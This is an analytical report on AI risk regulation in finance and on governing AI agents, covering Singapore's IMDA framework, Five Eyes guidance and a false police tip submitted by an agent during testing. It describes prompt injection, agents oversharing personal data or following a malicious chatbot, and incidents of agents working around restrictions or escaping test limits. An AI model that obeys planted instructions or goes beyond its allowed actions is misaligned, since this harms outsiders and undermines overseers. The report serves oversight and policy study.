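But a firm cannot tell from an example how far it can depart from the good version, such as whether quarterly checks are acceptable when monthly ones are good. A small insurer might copy the monthly comparison even though it has only six customers with recorded memory problems, too few to show anything. Examples also go out of date quickly when products change, and they can become requirements without anyone deciding that they should. In its article, Latham & Watkins expects supervisors to scrutinise AI more closely and advises firms to map their uses of AI against the FCA's examples.

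### Singapore's guidelines

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, proposed guidelines on AI risk management in November 2025 and took comments until the end of January 2026. MAS may have since issued a final version, which could differ from the draft.

The MAS draft resembles model risk management but covers more. It would apply to every financial institution, including insurers, and to generative AI and AI agents as well as older kinds of model. Firms would identify where they use AI, keep an inventory, and rate each use by its impact, its complexity and the firm's reliance on it. They would apply controls on everything from the choice of data to monitoring and later changes, in proportion to the rating. MAS proposed a 12-month transition period.

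| | United States | United Kingdom | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main text | Guidance of April 2026 | PRA principles of 2023; FCA examples of October 2026 | Draft guidelines of November 2025 |
| Firms | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets | Principles for certain banks; examples for financial firms generally | All financial institutions |
| Generative AI | Excluded | Not excluded | Included |
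| If a firm departs from it | No supervisory criticism for that alone | Supervisors may ask the firm to justify itself | No penalty for that alone, but MAS may take it into account when it assesses the firm |

Rating reliance separately is helpful for bought AI. Two banks could license the same credit model, one to decide applications automatically and the other to give loan officers a second opinion. The model's complexity and the impact of a wrong refusal are the same at both, but the first bank relies on the model far more and would need stronger controls. Adelard's table for nuclear sites grades autonomy for a similar reason. However, the second bank should check that its loan officers sometimes disagree with the model, because if they always follow it, the model is effectively making the decisions.

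In December 2024, MAS had already published a review of practice at selected banks, which found that some made up for information that suppliers withheld by doing extra testing of their own, preparing contingency plans and changing their contracts. SR 11-7 suggested the same remedies in 2011. They help a bank judge the outputs it can see, but they do not reveal what the supplier left out of the training data.

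### Making suppliers disclose more

A regulator can make suppliers hand over some of the missing evidence, as the EU's AI Act and the NHS standards do. Financial regulators have usually expected the bank to demand it instead, but a small building society has little leverage over a global software company.

RegAlert's *Summary of AI Roundtables* (2026) reports that minimum standards for AI suppliers came up in connection with roundtables the Bank of England held in late 2025. A standard for credit models could require suppliers to state which kinds of borrower the training data covered, how error rates differ between groups, and how much notice customers will get before an update. Suppliers would have to answer these questions only once, and every buyer would receive the same facts.

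Suppliers have some good reasons for secrecy. A criminal who knew which signs a fraud detection model uses could avoid them. A regulator can still require suppliers to disclose test results and known weaknesses without the code, though the buyer needs someone who can interpret them. The FCA has begun to address suppliers directly. Its *Our approach to Agentic AI*, published in November 2026, sets out expectations for technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms.

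### Testing together

Banks that use the same model could also pool their results. Suppose the model predicts a 3% default rate for borrowers over 70, but the true rate is 4%. A bank with 500 such borrowers expects 15 defaults and sees about 20. The standard deviation is 3.8, so the difference could easily be chance. If 20 similar banks combined their records, they would expect 300 defaults and see about 400. The standard deviation would be 17, so the model's error would be clear.

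Pooling can also reveal harm that no single bank would notice. If four lenders use unrelated models that each wrongly refuse 5% of good applicants, a good applicant who applies to all four has about a six-in-a-million chance of being refused by all of them. If all four use the same model in the same way, the chance is 5%. Each lender would see an acceptable error rate, while one good applicant in 20 could not borrow from any of them. This is a common-cause failure, because the same error at every lender removes the applicant's safeguard of trying another bank.

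British outsourcing guidance already allows pooled audits, in which several firms inspect a supplier together. Privacy and competition law make it harder to share customers' loan records, so a regulator or another trusted body might have to collect the results. The FCA's test schemes help individual firms try out their own uses of AI. TLT reports that participants in the PRA's roundtables thought these schemes were sufficient, and that most saw no case for a separate sandbox run by the Bank of England or the PRA.

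### Supervising the critical suppliers

When thousands of firms depend on the same few companies, regulators can supervise those companies directly. The three largest providers accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships in the British survey. The Treasury has designated four suppliers as "critical third parties". Wraight lists them as the relevant subsidiaries of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. The Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA were due to start overseeing them on 13 July 2026.

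This gives the regulators access that few customers could negotiate, but only to oversee resilience. They can address a cloud failure that stops payments at fifty banks, but the oversight does not establish whether a credit model running on the same computers is accurate or fair. The list includes no company whose main business is developing AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, even though a bank's chatbot may depend on one. The AI Consortium, which the Bank of England set up with industry in May 2025, is studying the risk of relying on a few model providers.

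Banks remain responsible for checking suppliers and planning for failures even after a supplier is designated. But a bank might treat official oversight of its supplier as a sign of quality.

### Paying an outside assurer

A bank that lacks the skills to examine a model can rely on a specialist firm to test it and report on it. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) wants to expand this industry. Its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted 524 companies offering AI assurance in Britain, which together added about £1 billion to the economy in 2024. It suggested this could pass £18.8 billion by 2035, growing about 30% a year, if barriers to AI adoption fell. The count includes companies that also do other work, and independent assurers make up a relatively small part of the market.

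The roadmap, which the Starmer government published in September 2025, planned an £11 million innovation fund and a consortium to develop a code of ethics and a skills framework for assurers, as well as guidance on the information they need. That government has since left office, and the present one does not appear to have reported what the consortium or the fund has achieved.

Access is the hardest of these problems to solve with voluntary measures. A company's financial auditor has a legal right to see its books, but an AI assurer generally sees only what the supplier agrees to show. A supplier that withholds its worst test results from the bank can therefore withhold them from the assurer too.

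An AI supplier that chooses and pays its own assurer can look for a lenient one. Credit ratings had the same problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that later collapsed, and the banks selling those securities paid for the ratings. Buyers could instead share the cost of assurance, or a regulator could appoint the assurer from an approved list. In either case, the assurer would need to state in its report which version of the model it tested and whose data it used, so that the bank could tell whether the results applied to its own borrowers.

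## AI agents: Singapore's guidance for systems that act on their own

An AI agent is software that plans and carries out actions to reach a goal someone has set. A chatbot can draft an email to a plumber, but an agent can find the plumber, send the email, agree a time and pay the bill. American bank supervisors left agents out of their 2026 guidance on models. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates telecoms and media, has written guidance for any organisation that deploys agents.

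IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) acknowledges that experts do not agree on a definition of AI agents. It describes them as having some independence in planning, deciding and acting over several steps. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on the careful adoption of agentic artificial intelligence services* defines them more narrowly, as systems that act without human intervention.

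Developers build most current agents on large language models and connect them to tools, such as a database, a payment service or a web browser. IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space (what its tools and permissions let it do) from its autonomy (how far it decides its own steps). An agent that can operate a browser has a very large action-space, because it can do almost anything a person can do on a website.

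### Why agents strain the older methods

Suppose a housing association, a non-profit landlord, buys an agent to handle tenants' repair requests. The agent reads messages, books contractors through their websites and orders parts. The association and its figures are invented.

Engineers can study a driverless pallet vehicle command by command because it has few commands. The housing agent chooses its steps for each request, so nobody can list them all in advance. To get a boiler repaired, it might order a part, complain to the manufacturer or give a contractor the code to the tenant's front door. The chance of a mistake also grows with the number of steps. If the agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, it completes a 30-step task without a mistake only about 74% of the time.

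Many of those steps take place on other organisations' systems, which the association cannot test or control. A contractor might redesign its booking page overnight. A criminal might hide instructions on a web page telling visiting agents to send him tenants' details, an attack known as prompt injection. The people harmed may also be unconnected to the association and unaware that it uses an agent.

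As with a hospital's AI scribe, the supplier may also replace the underlying model and so make the association's test results out of date.

### Limiting what the agent can reach

Singapore launched the framework on 22 January 2026. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a notice from the country's digital ministry, calls it the world's first comprehensive guide of its kind. IMDA issued version 1.5 on 20 May, after feedback from more than 60 companies, and updated it on 5 June. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

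IMDA asks a deployer to decide first whether the task suits an agent, since a fixed sequence of steps may work better. The deployer then considers how much harm a mistake could do, which depends on the agent's access to sensitive data and outside systems, and on whether anyone can reverse its actions. The deployer also considers what makes a mistake more likely, such as a complex task, great autonomy or a supplier that reveals little about its product.

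In one of the framework's case studies, the software company Dayos turned such factors into a rule. It scored each type of internal IT request by how severe a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

| Share of requests | Example | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets | Act alone, while a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks |
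| 30% | Failed connections between systems | Diagnose the fault and propose a fix for an engineer to approve |
| 10% | Security changes | Nothing |

Like Adelard's tables for nuclear sites, this method links how much a system may do on its own to how serious the consequences could be. The housing association could let its agent rebook missed appointments, require human approval for a new boiler, and send every report of a gas smell straight to a person. Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in licence fees, which suggests the method is workable, but the case study gives no error rate, so it doesn't show whether the method is safe.

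The deployer should then give the agent only the tools and data it needs. IMDA prefers software-enforced limits over instructions in a prompt, which an agent may bypass or "forget". For example, the association could give its agent a payment card that declines anything over £200, instead of telling it not to spend more. IMDA also recommends that each agent have its own identity, linked to a responsible person or department, and no more access than the person it acts for.

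Finally, the deployer has to judge whether the residual risk is "of a tolerable level". IMDA provides no figure or test for this.

### Naming the people responsible

IMDA suggests dividing responsibility among four groups. Senior managers decide what the organisation may use agents for, product teams build and test them, security staff protect them from attack, and users follow the rules and report faults. If the organisation buys an agent, the contract should also cover matters such as security and performance. If the supplier will not provide basic features such as logs of the agent's actions, IMDA advises the organisation to consider another supplier or limit what the agent does. The drug company MSD chose to limit its agents, by default restricting those built into bought software to the supplier's own system.

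The deployer should also decide which actions need a person's approval. IMDA's examples include payments, permanent deletions, messages to outsiders and anything unusual for that agent. If nobody is available to approve an action, the system should refuse it.

People who approve hundreds of requests may stop reading them, so IMDA recommends tracking how often they reject a proposal and how quickly they respond. These measures are easy to collect but hard to interpret. If the association's staff reject one booking in 1,000, the agent may be very good or the staff may be approving bookings without reading them. Planting a few wrong bookings, as the water company could do with pump commands, would help to show which.

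### Testing, monitoring and changes of model

IMDA wants deployers to test the whole sequence of actions as well as the final result. For example, an agent might book the right plumber but read another tenant's file first. Testers should check that the agent uses the right tools, follows the organisation's procedures, asks for approval when it should and copes with errors. They should repeat the tests, because an agent can respond differently to the same request.

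In a trial, Google and Singaporean government agencies tested agents that controlled a browser to carry out several public-sector tasks. When helping with applications for social assistance, the agent often included personal details that the application did not need. Its reasoning logs showed that it sometimes assumed it had to pass on everything it had received. In another test, a malicious chatbot instructed the agent to visit arbitrary web addresses, and the agent sometimes did. The housing association could run the first test itself by putting a tenant's medical history in a repair request and checking whether the plumber receives it.

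Tests should resemble real conditions, but IMDA warns against giving an agent access too early to tools that affect the real world. After testing, the deployer should introduce the agent gradually. GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, first gave coding agents only to its own staff, for use on less critical systems and without connections to outside tools.

Once the agent is in use, the deployer should keep logs that nobody can delete, set alerts for risky actions and decide in advance what each alert will trigger. IMDA suggests that a minor change to a prompt needs only a light review, while a new underlying model may need a full one. A deployer can follow this advice only if it knows about the change, so the association would need its supplier to announce new models or let it keep using the old one for a while.

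### What users need to know

People outside the organisation who deal with an agent, such as the tenants, should know that it is an agent, what it can do with their data and whom to contact when it goes wrong. Staff who work with it also need training in its common failures. IMDA adds that they should keep practising the underlying job. Somebody has to know which contractors to call if the agent fails.

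### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, an Anthropic model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website that collects tips about unsolved murders. It falsely indicated that it might have information about a case. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Anthropic was running its own model, so it was both provider and deployer, as Waymo is with its cars.

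The police learned of the tip when Anthropic told them on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after it was submitted. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them. *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) reports that they complained the company had not informed them for months.

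Most of the 81 days between the incident and the call to the police seem to have passed before Anthropic noticed it. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, relays a TechCrunch report that the company discovered the incident more than two months after it happened. If so, at most 19 days passed between the discovery and the call.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups this kind of behaviour with three others, including working around restrictions to reach data that requires a fee. Anthropic judged that all the cases had minimal real-world impact. In the Philadelphia case, this was partly because the police website's safeguards, not Anthropic's, sent the tip to spam. The company has since suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations and is changing its training to make such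 actions less likely.

### Which measures might have helped

The following analysis applies IMDA's recommendations to the published facts. It is not a finding by IMDA, Anthropic or the police, and Anthropic may already have had some of the recommended measures in place.

| Measure | Likely effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Software that blocks form submissions, or copies of websites instead of live ones | Prevention | The form could not have reached the police |
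| A list of permitted websites | Prevention | Nobody would have had reason to include a murder tip line |
| A person's approval before each submission | Probable prevention | A reviewer who read the form would have stopped it |
| An instruction not to submit real forms | Possible prevention | The model might not have followed it |
| An alert for forms sent to public bodies | Much shorter delay | Staff could have seen the submission the same day |
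| Periodic audits of a sample of logs | Slightly better chance of a shorter delay | One bad action is easy to miss among many |
| User training and supplier contracts | None | Anthropic ran its own model, and no ordinary user was involved |

Each preventive measure has a drawback. If an agent cannot submit forms, testers cannot tell whether it would have completed one correctly. Copies of websites avoid this problem, but somebody has to build them, and they lack some of the surprises of the live internet. Having a reviewer approve each submission would be tedious on a large scale. If the agent visited 10,000 pages and tried to send a form on one in ten, the reviewer would face 1,000 requests, nearly all of them harmless.

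Random audits would probably have missed the tip, because a reviewer who reads 2% of the runs has a 2% chance of seeing any particular one. A targeted search for forms sent to police, courts or hospitals would have been much more likely to find it, provided somebody had thought of those categories beforehand.

A test of whether the agent completed its example task would have counted a correctly filled and submitted form as a success. Only a separate check on whether the agent should have attempted the task would have caught the mistake.

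IMDA's recommendations on identity would have helped the police little. They concern whether an agent can identify itself to its own organisation, its user and other agents, while the police needed to know who had sent the form. A label in the form with a contact address might have let them alert Anthropic in July, if anybody had looked in the spam folder. IMDA also recommends a way to report agents' failures but sets no deadline for telling outsiders affected by them. Even a 72-hour deadline, counted from when Anthropic discovered the tip, would have brought the notice forward by only about two weeks.

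### Advice from five countries' security agencies

Six cyber security agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States published their own guide, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026), on 1 May 2026. It advises organisations to anticipate what could go wrong, assess the effect on their operations and continuously monitor their agents. It also suggests considering other solutions for repetitive work, including dropping low-value tasks. For example, if the housing association's agent would spend half its time chasing a form that no one reads, it would be safer to stop using the form than to automate the work.

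The two guides recommend many of the same methods. A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* notes that the agencies, like IMDA, recommend building in controls from the outset and deploying agents gradually. The guides differ more in how far they encourage adoption. PAI Platform's *Five Eyes Agencies Issue Joint Guidance on Careful Adoption of Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the agencies recommend never giving an agent broad access to sensitive data or critical systems, and using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

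IMDA accepts some riskier uses if the controls are strong enough. Its case studies include a payroll agent at the data privacy company Terminal 3. The agent never sees salaries or bank details, and secure hardware blocks any action outside the limits that the head of human resources sets each month, including a cap on the total transfer. Paying a whole company's wages is not a low-risk task, so a firm that strictly followed the agencies' advice would probably not give it to an agent.

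The agencies' rule is simpler for a small organisation to apply, but the organisation must still recognise which tasks are low-risk. Trying out example tasks on random web pages probably seemed low-risk, but one of the pages was a murder tip line. Restricting what the agent can do on any page, as IMDA recommends, does not require the organisation to identify risky tasks in advance.

### A missing standard of acceptable risk

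Neither approach defines how much risk is acceptable. In *Guardrails for growth*, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also puts the lack of definitions of harm and acceptable risk first in its list of gaps. It argues that government, which is accountable to Parliament, must ultimately decide which risks society should accept.

A deployer needs such a standard to finish its assessment. Suppose the housing association receives 200 reports of dangerous gas faults a year, and its agent puts 1% of them in the ordinary repairs queue, where they would wait for days. A second check, costing £40,000 a year, would catch one of these two faults. The association has identified the hazard, estimated the risk and found a control, but without the standard it still cannot tell whether to buy the check, or whether to use the agent at all.

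| Possible standard | Result |
|---|---|
| No worse than the staff it replaces, who misplaced three reports a year | Acceptable without the check |
| No more than one misplaced report in ten years | Unacceptable even with the check |
| As low as reasonably practicable | Depends on what counts as gross disproportion |

For the last row, suppose that one misplaced report in 200 leads to a death, and that preventing a death is worth £2 million. The check would then prevent harm worth £10,000 a year and cost four times as much. An inspector might or might not consider that disproportion gross.

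Gas safety has established law and experienced inspectors, but many of the other mistakes an agent could make fall in areas that have neither. Nobody has said how many false police reports, leaked door codes or unwanted contracts would be tolerable in a year, or how to weigh these harms against each other. The association also cannot tell when its list of harms is complete, because the agent's tasks are open-ended.

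The committee also wants incident reporting to be mandatory. The UK's AI Security Institute relies on voluntary cooperation, which does not guarantee that companies will disclose incidents. The issue had already come up in September, after OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. In a letter published as *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked the AI minister what reporting requirements applied and whether they were adequate.

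Shared reports would give deployers some of the failure rates they lack. But much of the committee's report is about the developers of the most capable models. If Parliament imposed the reporting duty only on them, the housing association would not have to report a false tip sent by its own agent. The duty also needs a definition of harm. Without one, companies might report every misdirected email or omit a murder tip because it went to spam. California's rules for driverless cars rely heavily on crash reports, which left a similar gap for dangerous driving that hurt nobody.

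### Whether fixed thresholds would be premature

Regulators have good reasons not to set numerical limits yet. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing for MPs, describes continuing disagreement about what the risks of AI are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. A limit set now could write one side's guess into law. IMDA also added new risk factors to its framework within four months of publishing it, including the complexity of the whole system and the use of outside suppliers.

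A limit is also of little use if nobody can check compliance. To show with 95% confidence that an agent sends a harmful message no more than once in 100,000 tasks, a deployer would need to run about 300,000 varied tasks without a harmful message. The supplier might change the model before the deployer finished testing. And a limit strict enough for an agent that summarises meetings would be far too lax for one that pays wages.

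Autokaam's *Five Eyes Guts Agentic Rollouts, Bleeds the Productivity Pitch* quotes the security agencies' advice that, until evaluation methods and standards mature, organisations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly. Organisations should plan for this by "prioritizing resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". A landlord can follow this advice without knowing its agent's failure rate, for instance by letting the agent make only bookings that staff can cancel.

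These objections are stronger against a single number for all agents than against rules for particular actions, which a regulator could set now and revise later. For example, a regulator could require a person to read every report of a gas smell, or forbid agents from contacting the police without approval. Neither rule depends on an estimate of how often the agent fails, and an inspector could check both from the logs. The landlord would still have to judge the harms that no regulator had thought of, but it would no longer have to decide by itself what is acceptable for the worst known harms.
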